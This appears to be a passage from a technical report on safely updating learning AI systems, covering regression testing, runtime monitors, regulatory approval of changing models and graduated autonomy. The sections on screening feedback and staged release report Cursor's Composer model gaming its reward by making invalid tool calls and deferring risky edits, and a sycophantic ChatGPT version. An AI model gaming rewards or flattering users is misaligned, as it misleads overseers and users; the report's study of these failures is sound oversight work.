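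Another approach is to compare the two versions case by case. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) define an update's compatibility score as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. They trained a simple model to predict hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. A standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. They also found, in experiments with people, that an incompatible update can make a person and a model do worse together even when the model itself is more accurate.

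Like accuracy, the compatibility score needs to be checked for each category as well as overall. If the drone's 18 extra helicopter failures were its only new errors, the overall score would be 99.8%, but the score for helicopters alone would be 91%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found many such reversals in published language models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new versions in five updates missed 25% to 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly, although four of the five new versions scored higher overall. The old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly, so some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On school math problems, where most of the old versions did much better, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 3% to 24%. Several reversals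 can occur even when overall accuracy barely changes. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a software fix that moved accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5% but changed the results of 11 tests, 8 of which switched between being right under every setting and being wrong under every setting.

### From feedback to release

Engineers can begin by screening the feedback. For each item, they need to know who gave it, when, what that person could see and which version of the policy was running. *SCI* (2025) proposes a system that learns from people's corrections and, for this reason, timestamps each item and ties it to a version. With such records, engineers can spot an operator whose answers change late in a shift, or an account whose feedback pushes in one direction, and can remove bad feedback later. A second expert can review the answers that matter most.

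This takes expert time, and it can remove the wrong items. A rule that discards minority opinions would discard the judgment of the one operator who recognized the walker. In the intensive-care study, majority votes consistently produced suboptimal models. Sylolypavan and colleagues usually got the best results by combining only those consultants' grades that a model could learn to reproduce. Consistent grades can still be poor, however, as can consistent corrections to a robot arm.

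Screening training examples can create a new fault. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer, Cursor's programming model, had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor had to put those examples back and count them as failures.

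The system can then train a candidate, a copy of the policy that learns from the screened feedback while the old policy stays in control. This keeps a bad update from controlling the drone until someone has tested it, though it doesn't detect bad updates by itself. It also delays corrections, so a drone that is missing people in pale jackets will go on missing them until the candidate is ready.

Training can also discourage regressions directly. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

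total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger *λ* makes the candidate preserve more of the old version's successes. In the simulated updates, some extra compatibility reduced accuracy little or not at all, but high compatibility could reduce it noticeably.

The next check runs the update on a fixed set of past cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact set that covers the main tasks and every important failure seen before, and runs automatically whenever the model or its surroundings change. For the drone, each task would have its own minimum success rate, and some limits, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, would allow no exceptions. These tests catch updates that make the drone forget what it had learned, or that fix a problem in one situation but fail in others. They take a lot of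 work to build, especially for rare events, and they cover only what somebody thought to include. A recording also can't show what would have happened if the drone had turned left instead of right, so many of the tests require a simulator.

A candidate that passes can run beside the old policy. It receives the same camera images and logs what it would do, but only the old policy flies. This catches problems with current conditions that the fixed cases don't cover, such as a new camera or the first snow. Running both policies uses more computing power, and somebody has to judge the cases where they disagree.

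Disagreement alone doesn't show which policy is right. Sheng and Lu measured how much each update shifted a model's answer probabilities. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old version had answered correctly, the size of this shift identified new errors almost perfectly, because changing a correct answer always produces an error. When they included questions that the old version had answered incorrectly, a new error had a larger shift than another randomly chosen case only 67% to 77% of the time, because many of the changes now corrected a wrong answer or replaced it with another wrong one.

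Like the expert's recordings in behavioral cloning, the log from silent running never includes situations that only the candidate's own errors would lead to. It also can't show how people would respond to the new behavior.

A staged release tests both. The candidate first controls a few drones, or one drone in easy conditions such as open ground in daylight, and is given more drones or harder conditions if it performs well. A bad update then harms fewer people, though those in the first stage bear more of the risk. A small stage provides little evidence about rare events. In the helicopter example, the first 500 cases would include about 10 helicopters, and the worse policy would handle all 10 correctly about 35% of the time.

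The stages have to measure the right things, as OpenAI's A/B test showed. Cursor did better in a case Jackson and colleagues describe. Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this by tracking how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward.

Finally, engineers need to be able to restore the old policy. They have to keep it working, along with the software and data it needs, and decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback. *SCI* proposes an automatic rollback after a set number of consecutive drops in its performance score. This would catch a steady decline but not a system that has learned to raise its score by pleasing people. A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. The ChatGPT version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too, according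 to The Decoder. And unless engineers also remove the feedback that caused a regression, the next update may cause the same regression.

A system can also return to the old model for only some cases, but this is less reliable. Sheng and Lu used the old model for the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points compared with always using the new model. They chose the warning signal for each trial after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse.

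### Limiting what the policy may do

Even a well-tested policy may meet a situation that no test covered. Runtime monitoring guards against this while the system is working. In one form, called runtime assurance, a separately verified component checks what the policy is about to do and overrides it if necessary.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement can limit a learned policy instead of a human pilot.

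The safeguard has two main parts, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor must anticipate violations. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) points out that a simple monitor detects a violation only after it has happened. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that obey the rules from states in which the system can keep obeying them. Suppose the drone is flying at 10 meters per second toward a tree and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. At 6 meters from the tree, it hasn't hit anything, but a collision is already unavoidable if braking is its only escape. The monitor has to act at 10 meters, or slightly earlier to allow for its own delay.

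In the Simplex design, the monitor then switches to the backup controller, which might simply brake and hover. Other designs change the policy's command as little as safety requires. Either way, the guarantee holds regardless of how the policy works, so engineers don't have to repeat the verification after each update, a major advantage for a system that learns in service. But the guarantee requires an accurate model of the drone and its surroundings, and strong wind or a misjudged distance could invalidate it. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

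The original Simplex design also needs a trusted backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes that requirement and includes a proof that the system stays safe even if neither the main controller nor the backup has been verified.

A monitor can also be too restrictive. It lets the policy act only where engineers have proved that the backup can recover, and they often can't prove this for every situation where it can. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) widens the permitted area by switching between several backup controllers. The system kept a mobile robot safe when faults were deliberately introduced, and it also protected a controller trained by behavioral cloning. In *LabGuard* (2026), safety rules for simulated laboratory robots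 interfered little with the work, intervening at most 0.5% of the time without lowering task success. But in most of the tests the safety layer itself counted the violations, so it could have missed some.

No such limit covers everything. A minimum-distance rule could catch the drone's failure to give way to a helicopter, but it would do nothing for a walker whom the drone flies past at a safe height. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) identifies this as an inherent problem: a monitor may not recognize dangers outside its specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe. She proposes that the monitor report violations to human operators and adapt if they change the specification after inspecting a failure.

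The proposal is a short outline, but it builds on a tested method. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, attached a monitor to networks that classify images. The monitor compares a network's internal activity on each image with its typical activity for the class it has chosen. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, a person gives the correct label. When the network was wrong, the label becomes training data for a copy of the network. When the network was right, the warning was false, and too many false warnings cause the monitor to raise its threshold for that class:

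new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × (labels needed ÷ labels collected)

Lukina and colleagues tested this on five sets of images, with the network originally trained on only about half the classes. Between 67% and 81% of the monitor's warnings were correct, and it beat three simpler monitors on four of the five sets. The retrained copies classified 54% to 97% of test images correctly, compared with 79% to 99% for networks trained on all the classes from the start. They intend the copy to assist the monitor, not to replace the original network.

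They also assume that a person is always available and always gives the correct label. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot version that predicts errors from past work and asks for help. However, it had only one supervisor per task, and the robots' mistakes were relatively easy to undo.

The assumption matters because a monitor that learns from people can also learn their mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a tired operator wrongly marks a warning at distance 1.5 as false. If the monitor needs 50 labels for that class and has collected 100, the threshold could rise to 1.25, and the monitor would no longer warn about anything between 1 and 1.25. It would also no longer be the fixed component that engineers had verified. One way to combine the two ideas is to apply an operator's feedback immediately if it makes the monitor stricter,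 but to subject any change that loosens it to the same checks as a policy update. Even a stricter monitor can cause harm, for example by making a drone stop in a helicopter's path, so engineers would still have to verify the backup controller for the new limits.

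## Getting approval for a system that keeps changing

An update can pass all of these checks and still need a regulator's approval. Regulators approve a medical device or an aircraft system on evidence about one version, and learning during operation replaces that version. A full review of every update would keep the evidence current, but a system that learned daily would need a review every day.

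This problem is more serious if the system learns continuously, changing its own policy while it works. The search drone, for example, might start flying past pale boulders a minute after its operator dismissed one. Two drones with different operators would soon behave differently, and nobody could test a version before it flew. Alternatively, the drone could just record her dismissal. Engineers would collect such records, train and test a new version, and release it to the whole fleet, with the policy fixed between releases. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system that changes in operation "learning AI" and one that stays fixed "learned AI".

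### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the maker has made them. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

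- a description of each planned change and the performance it has to achieve
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. It advises makers to propose only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The device has to keep its intended use. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorized plan has legal force. A maker who wants to depart from the plan will probably need a new submission first, and the FDA can go to court over a device that was changed without one. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

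The guidance does not rule out continuous learning. A plan has to specify whether changes will be automatic or reviewed by people, how often they will happen, and whether they will be the same on all devices. The FDA "will consider" automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far the device can adapt. Every change also has to pass its tests on data kept away from the developers. In practice, this favors updates that people review over automatic ones.

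### One alarm threshold

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's readings show signs of instability. Under its plan, the maker can retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as the share of real episodes it detects (its sensitivity) stays within an agreed margin of the original version's.

Suppose such software gives each patient's readings a score from 0 to 1 and sounds an alarm at 0.60. At this threshold, it detects 95% of episodes. Clinicians mark many alarms between 0.60 and 0.70 as false, and the learning method would raise the threshold to 0.70. The authorized plan permits any threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 if false alarms fall significantly and the maker shows, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity has dropped by less than 2 percentage points.

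The maker first has to find out whether the clinicians were right. A nurse may dismiss a correct alarm because she is already treating the patient, and when the system misses a patient, there is no alarm for anyone to correct. The FDA expects makers to explain how they will establish the truth and why their method is the best available. Here, a panel of doctors could review the records of all the patients, including those who set off no alarm.

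The maker then tests the new threshold on other records, usually from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so the main danger is that the software will miss episodes it used to detect. The table shows three possible results.

| Episodes in the test | Detections lost | Estimated drop in sensitivity | Largest plausible drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
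| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | Pass |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | Fail |
| 100 | 0 | 0 points | 3.6 points | Fail |

The update in the last row loses no detections but still fails, because 100 episodes are too few to rule out a drop of more than 2 points. If each hospital records five episodes a week, 20 hospitals would need ten weeks to collect 1,000. The next update may need a fresh set, since developers who reuse test data gradually learn what passes. Even if updates need no new submission, developers might update the device only a few times a year.

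The margin is measured against the original version because small losses can add up. If each update could lose 2 points compared with the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 85%, and each would pass. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the one just before it.

If the modified device meets the 0.70 threshold, the maker documents the change, updates the labeling, tells users and releases the new version. The maker then monitors the device in use, and the guidance includes a question about whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version. If the modified device misses the threshold, the maker records the failure and keeps the old version.

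The maker would need a new submission to use a threshold of 0.80, which is outside the plan's range, or to make a new claim about what the device can do. In the FDA's example, the maker retrains the software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan did not cover prediction or how to test it, so the maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission. The maker also couldn't give each hospital its own threshold unless the plan had described such local changes and the conditions that justify them.

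These limits conflict with one of the main reasons for using live feedback, which is that designers can't foresee every situation. Suppose the clinicians' corrections show that many false alarms happen when nurses turn a patient over. The best solution may be to add a signal from a motion sensor in the bed. If nobody thought of this when writing the plan, the maker has to apply again. A plan therefore mainly speeds up improvements that the maker expected.

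The FDA is considering a more flexible approach to devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorization in return for strong monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes afterwards (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). One option under consideration is for clinicians to review samples of a device's output periodically. Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year and to finalize its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

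### The AI Act and feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to many industries. High-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Under Article 43.4, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered the change, and describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

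If the alarm software were a high-risk system under the Act, its new threshold could take effect without another assessment, provided that the original documents described the permitted range and how the provider would keep the system compliant. A new intended purpose would require another assessment. The Act allows for continuous learning more explicitly than the FDA does, but these provisions set no standard for how specific a predetermined change has to be. "The threshold may adapt to clinicians' feedback" would leave far more room for learning than "the threshold may move between 0.55 and 0.75", but would give an assessor much less to check.

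Feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, are a danger specific to systems that learn from their own use. Article 15(4) of the Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

The alarm software could easily develop such a loop. Once the threshold is 0.70, clinicians can correct only the alarms for higher scores. If they dismiss many of those too, the threshold will rise again, and the missed episodes will never enter the data. The provider could break the loop by having clinicians review a random sample of cases in which no alarm sounded, though this would take more of their time.

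These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until assessors start work, providers can't be sure how much learning the exception will allow.

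### Aviation's preference for frozen models

Aviation regulators are more cautious. Under the FAA's roadmap, a designer may record data from a system in service, retrain its model and release an updated version, but each version must go through safety assurance, the work of showing that its risks are acceptable. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often designers can update a system. Designers of a system that learns in flight can't assure every version, so they would have to show that the learning process itself is safe.

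The FAA calls methods for approving a system that keeps changing "a lower priority". In 2024 it expected these methods to stay at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. It thought regulators might agree on methods for safety-critical frozen models in three to five years. The FAA is concerned that a system could learn something false, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than it was at approval.

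The roadmap suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification resembles the periodic rechecks of pilots, which ATTRACTOR's researchers used as a model in work they hoped would inform certification. But the FAA rejects the comparison with people and wants designers to treat AI as a tool. Its roadmap deliberately avoids talking about trust in AI because the designer is responsible for what the system does. That responsibility is hard to assign when an operator's feedback has produced a policy that the designer never saw.

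One possible solution is runtime assurance, which keeps a learning policy within fixed limits. The FAA plans research on it but asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't in charge to begin with. The search drone needs its learning policy because a backup controller that only brakes and hovers may be perfectly safe but won't find the walker.

European policy also centers on frozen models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers models that finish learning before approval and do not change in operation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* makes this guidance the basis for new aviation rules that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal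 covers AI that assists people or works with them, and that a second, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each part of aviation. The AI Act's exception for continued learning therefore doesn't give an aircraft designer an accepted way to certify a system that learns in flight.

A system that keeps changing may win approval on a search drone sooner than on an airliner. The FAA wants to gain experience where the risks are lower, and it names small drones as a good place to start. It suggests that level D, the second least demanding of its five levels of rigor, may be enough for a small drone's systems even when their failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, level D is for systems whose failure would have only minor effects.

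### The risk of waiting

The conditions a model works in can change even when the model is frozen. A hospital may buy new blood-oxygen sensors or start admitting sicker patients, and its alarm software will still apply what it learned from the old sensors and patients. Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals, for example, stopped working well during the San Francisco power failure. The FAA acknowledges that a frozen model may perform differently if conditions move outside the range its designer considered. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive both to changes in their operating context and to model updates, so either leaving a model alone or changing it can be risky.

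The argument for reviewing updates before release is that a faulty one can affect every device at once. Suppose a sound update would prevent 5 harmful errors a month across all the hospitals that use it, and review takes three months. Reviewing a sound update then allows 15 errors that it would have prevented. If one update in ten is faulty and review always catches it, the delay allows an average of 13.5 errors per update (90% of 15). Review therefore prevents more errors than it allows only if a faulty update would cause more than 135 extra errors before engineers withdrew it.

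For a small change to an alarm in a few hospitals, 135 extra errors may be unlikely. In aviation a single error can kill hundreds of people, so counting errors understates the case for review. The result also depends on how quickly engineers would notice the fault. Good monitoring reduces the harm a bad update can do, which is the argument for the exchange the FDA is considering for generative AI. But monitoring works best for faults that people can see. Clinicians will complain within hours if the software starts sounding false alarms all night. If it stops detecting some episodes, each patient's decline may look like the ordinary course of a serious illness, and showing that the update was to blame could take months of careful comparison.

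## Deciding how far the system may act alone

A regulator's approval limits what a system may do. Within those limits, someone still has to choose its level of autonomy, which is how much it may do without human approval or supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that this is a design decision separate from the system's capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A drone that could fly a whole search alone may still have to wait for approval if a mistake would do enough harm.

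The drone should have a separate level of autonomy for each kind of task, because it may search open ground well but give way to helicopters badly. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends this approach and gives the example of a software team with an AI coding agent. The agent installs routine updates to outside software by itself, because the team trusts its automated tests to catch mistakes. It also builds ordinary features alone, but has to consult the team if a specification is ambiguous. Someone has to approve its plan before it changes the code that checks users' identities. The team writes these levels down and revises them as it sees how each kind of work goes.

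A record of live feedback suits this kind of decision, because every approval, veto or takeover concerns a particular action in a particular situation.

### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm. The system chooses a level of autonomy along with every action, and learns from people's responses which level suits which situation. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck on a narrow road. To get past, the car has to enter the oncoming lane before it can see whether anything is coming. The table shows the system's four levels of autonomy, with the costs from one simulation.

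| Level | What the person does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Drives | 10 |
| Verified autonomy | Approves or refuses each action beforehand | 2, plus 3 for a refusal |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can take over | 1, plus 10 for a takeover |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | 0 |

The system predicts how the person will respond to each action, in each situation, at each level. It starts by treating all responses as equally likely and updates its predictions as responses come in. A planner uses these predictions to find the actions and levels with the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of the actions themselves.

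Suppose the person is equally likely to object whether she is approving actions or supervising them, and call this chance *q*. Leaving out the cost of the action and whatever the car does after a refusal:

cost of requesting approval = 2 + 3*q*

cost of acting under supervision = 1 + 10*q*

Supervision costs less than approval when *q*, the chance of objection, is below 1/7, or about 14%. At 5%, supervision costs 1.5 and approval costs 2.15. At 30%, supervision costs 4 and approval costs 2.9. The comparison resembles the ask-or-act rule for single questions, except that the system chooses among several kinds of help.

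The system accounts for the risk of error in two ways. Designers can build known dangers into its model of the world, for example by giving a crash a very large penalty. The system accounts for other dangers only by predicting refusals and takeovers. If the car's sensors can't detect black ice, the system can still learn to predict takeovers on winter mornings, provided the driver sees the ice and reacts.

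Unsupervised driving has no penalty in the table, so a system free to choose would often choose it. To prevent this, designers list the permitted levels of autonomy for each combination of situation and action, and the system must get a person's permission before trying a level that isn't on the list. If drivers rarely take over when the car passes obstacles in daylight and light traffic, it can request permission to pass them unsupervised in those conditions. Basich and colleagues recommend a stricter starting list where failure would be worse.

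However, stricter limits don't always mean a lower level of autonomy. In one simulation, the car needed approval before it entered the oncoming lane. Once there, it could only continue under supervision or hand over the controls, because stopping to wait for approval would be dangerous.

In another simulation, a robot delivering packages on a campus had to deal with doors and crosswalks. On its first trip along a fixed route, it requested approval for 45.8% of its actions. By the 25th trip it was carrying out half of its actions under supervision, and by the 150th it did 87.5% alone and left the rest to a person. This took about 275 responses, most of them early on, from programs standing in for people. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can learn a person's pattern of responses, but not that real supervisors have such a pattern.

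### What the convergence result assumes

Basich and colleagues proved that their system converges. With enough experience, it ends up using the lowest-cost level in every situation, whatever its forecast was at the start. The proof needs several conditions:

- every combination of situation and action keeps coming up
- the person's responses follow a fixed pattern, with some random variation
- the system can reach the best level from its starting level in steps that the person would permit

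The robot on the fixed route did not meet the first condition. It learned the best levels for nearly all the situations on its route, but stayed at about 90% of the situations across the whole campus. With random routes it got close to 100%, though this took about 450 trips. A search drone may meet a rescue helicopter only a few times a year, so the level for that situation could take decades to settle.

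The assumption that people respond in a fixed pattern is also a strong one. Basich and colleagues analyzed real takeovers by two safety drivers in a prototype car and found large differences between them. The strongest correlation between a feature of the situation and a type of takeover was −0.55, for one driver; for the other, the same correlation was −0.17. People also change as they get to know a system. In one simulation, the person answered correctly only 60% of the time at first but improved with each trip, and the system still learned quickly. The researchers did not simulate a person who became less careful.

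The main limit of the result is that the "best" level of autonomy is the one with the lowest cost given how the supervisor actually responds, and the proof doesn't require her responses to be right. If she stops watching, she takes over less often, so supervised driving appears to have a lower cost and the system has more reason to request permission to drive unsupervised. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a person's poor understanding of the system affects the level it settles on, and they assume that she knows its abilities well enough to stop it from doing anything it can't handle. The result is useful under that assumption, but without it the system settles on a level that reflects the supervisor's mistakes.

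Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, drop the assumption that the operator is a single, unchanging person. In their example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice, which expert operators can manage and apprentices can't. Each is on duty half the time, so the original system learns that human help on ice works about 50% of the time and never uses that route. The new version takes account of who is on duty and whether that person is busy or tired, so it crosses the ice when an expert is available. But it needs information about each operator's state, and tiredness is hard to measure.

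### Finding features the system lacks

A person's responses can also look random because the system ignores something that matters to her. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a delivery robot that records only whether a door is open or closed. The supervisor approves half of its requests to open closed doors and refuses the rest. If the robot also recorded each door's size, it would find that she approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one.

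The algorithm looks for situations that have come up at least 30 times but where it still can't predict the response with confidence. It then checks which of the robot's unused sensory features correlate best with the responses. It trains a new predictive model that includes the most promising feature, using three quarters of the data, and tests the model on the rest. If the predictions improve by a set margin, the robot starts using the feature. The process requires no extra work from the supervisor.

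In simulation, the researchers included misleading features, such as door colors that matched door sizes in one building. With varied routes, the algorithm added only the features that the simulated supervisor used, and the robot reached the best level of autonomy in nearly all situations. On a fixed route, the algorithm never learned that visibility mattered at crosswalks, because the robot used only one. It still did far better than the original system, which found the best level in fewer than 40% of the situations it had visited.

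The method can find only features that the robot's sensors already record. Those features explain the supervisor's behavior, which may have little to do with danger. In another of the researchers' examples, a driver takes over from a car that is waiting safely because other cars are queuing behind it. The system can learn to expect a takeover whenever there is a queue, but this would not show that waiting had become unsafe.

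### A staged plan for a small satellite

A simpler approach leaves the choice of level entirely to people. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out a six-phase plan for a learned policy on a CubeSat, a satellite small enough to carry by hand. The policy chooses between three commands: drift, turn the solar panels toward the sun, or slow the spinning wheels that control the satellite's orientation. The phases are:

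1. train and test the policy on a simulated copy of the satellite
2. study its choices until operators understand them
3. test it on a model of the satellite on the ground
4. test it on the satellite in orbit
5. let it recommend actions, with a person approving each one
6. let it act alone, with people approving types of action in advance

In practice, the last two phases would overlap. As operators came to trust the policy with one category of decision, they could let it make those decisions alone while still approving the others. They might let it charge the battery by itself, for example, long before they let it fire a thruster.

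Whitney and Melville carried out the first four phases but not the last two, so the satellite provides no evidence about whether recommendations build justified trust. In orbit, the policy only logged what it would have done, so a software error that put wheel speeds in the wrong columns of its input could not affect the satellite's actions. The policy itself was not ready either. When the researchers varied the battery charge and wheel speed in simulation, its choices at first looked random. After more training in harder conditions, it mostly drifted, whatever the readings.

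The trial also showed that cutting down a record can easily make it useless. To fit the limits on data sent to the ground, the team at first kept only the policy's choices. This made it difficult to match each choice with the satellite's condition at the time, which was necessary to judge whether the choice was right. The team later restored the missing readings.

### How much a clean record proves

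Suppose operators review 300 of the drone's decisions near trees and find no errors. The true error rate *p* could still be above zero. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The operators can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%, a figure called the 95% upper bound.

This assumes that the operators notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the chance that a decision leads to a reported error is 0.8*p*. The bound of 1% then applies to 0.8*p*, so *p* itself could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%.

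Whether such a bound is low enough depends on the stakes. In the earlier ask-or-act example, the break-even point was 0.83%, so a bound of 1% would be slightly too high.

The decisions also have to be independent and representative. If the drone makes 300 decisions in one calm afternoon over one wood, a fault that appears only in wind would not show up. A record that combines different situations can also mislead. If 290 of the decisions were over open ground and 10 were near helicopters, the upper bound for helicopters comes from those 10 alone and is about 26%. This is why *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for each class of action. It also warns against recording only the actions the system carried out, because that leaves out the proposals people rejected.

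An approval percentage is not very informative without the number of cases behind it. Nine approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the 95% range for the true rate is about 56% to nearly 100% with 10 cases and 82% to 95% with 100.

Allowing repeated attempts at a test also weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A drone with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making 300 decisions without an error. If it can try again after each failure, its chance of a clean run within ten attempts is about 40%. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how many attempts to allow, or count the errors from all of them.

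### What survives an update

A clean record applies to the policy that produced it. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts it, changing the model, its instructions or the surrounding software reopens the question that the record was meant to settle. An update could raise or lower the error rate, and the 300 earlier decisions do not directly show which. A system that updates every day may never build a long enough record for any one version.

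Some of the evidence can carry over, however. If the new version decides differently from the old one only occasionally, its error rate can't be much higher:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of decisions that changed

Suppose engineers run both versions on 300 new situations and the versions agree every time. By the same calculation as before, probably no more than 1% of decisions changed. The bound on the old version's error rate was also 1%, so the new version's error rate is probably no more than 2%. Two bounds at 95% confidence give at least 90% confidence in the total. A computer can compare the versions' decisions, so experts need to judge only the cases where they disagree.

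The 300 situations must resemble those the new version will meet, and engineers must not have used them to train it. The bound is also weak if the update changes many decisions. If 5% of decisions changed, the bound would be above 6% until someone checked whether the changes were improvements.

The experts' judgments of past cases also remain useful as test questions, as long as the right answers haven't changed. Earlier evidence is still useful for parts of the system that the update didn't change, such as a separately verified limit on how close the drone can fly to a tree.

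### When takeovers become rarer

Many designers would treat a falling takeover rate as a reason to grant more autonomy. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents that learn one professional's way of working. An agent can move up a level of autonomy on a skill only if the professional corrects a smaller share of its outputs than three review periods earlier, and that share is below a fixed limit. If an automated quality score is available, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorize the promotion.

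If a reviewer gradually stops reading the agent's outputs, corrections will fall, which would help the agent meet both conditions on corrections even if its work hasn't improved. Weber and Taneja recognize this and recommend monitoring the reviewer as well. Their rule can also hold back a good agent. An agent that needed no corrections three periods ago can't improve on that, so the rule, read strictly, would never promote it. Weber and Taneja tested ways to improve an agent's outputs, using another AI model as the judge, but they did not test whether the rule promotes an agent at the right time.

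The problem is that the number of takeovers depends on two things that the operator's record does not separate. If she never takes over needlessly:

takeovers = errors × share of errors that the supervisor catches

In the earlier example of the drone that drifted toward trees, both had fallen.

Planted errors can show whether an operator takes over less often because the drone makes fewer errors or because she misses more of them. Suppose takeovers fall from 40 to 20 per thousand decisions. In each period, the drone's engineers also add 20 known errors to the operator's display, such as a recorded image of a walker that the detector has marked as a rock. She catches 16 in the first period and 8 in the second.

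| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 1,000 decisions | 40 | 20 |
| Planted errors caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Estimated errors per 1,000 decisions | 50 | 50 |

The drone probably hasn't improved, so the fall in takeovers is a reason to help the operator rather than to trust the drone. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors. The operator's true catch rate in the second period could be from about 19% to 64%, which would mean the drone makes between 31 and 105 errors per thousand decisions. Planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and they must not put anyone in danger. If operators learn to recognize planted errors, they will catch those and still miss the real ones.

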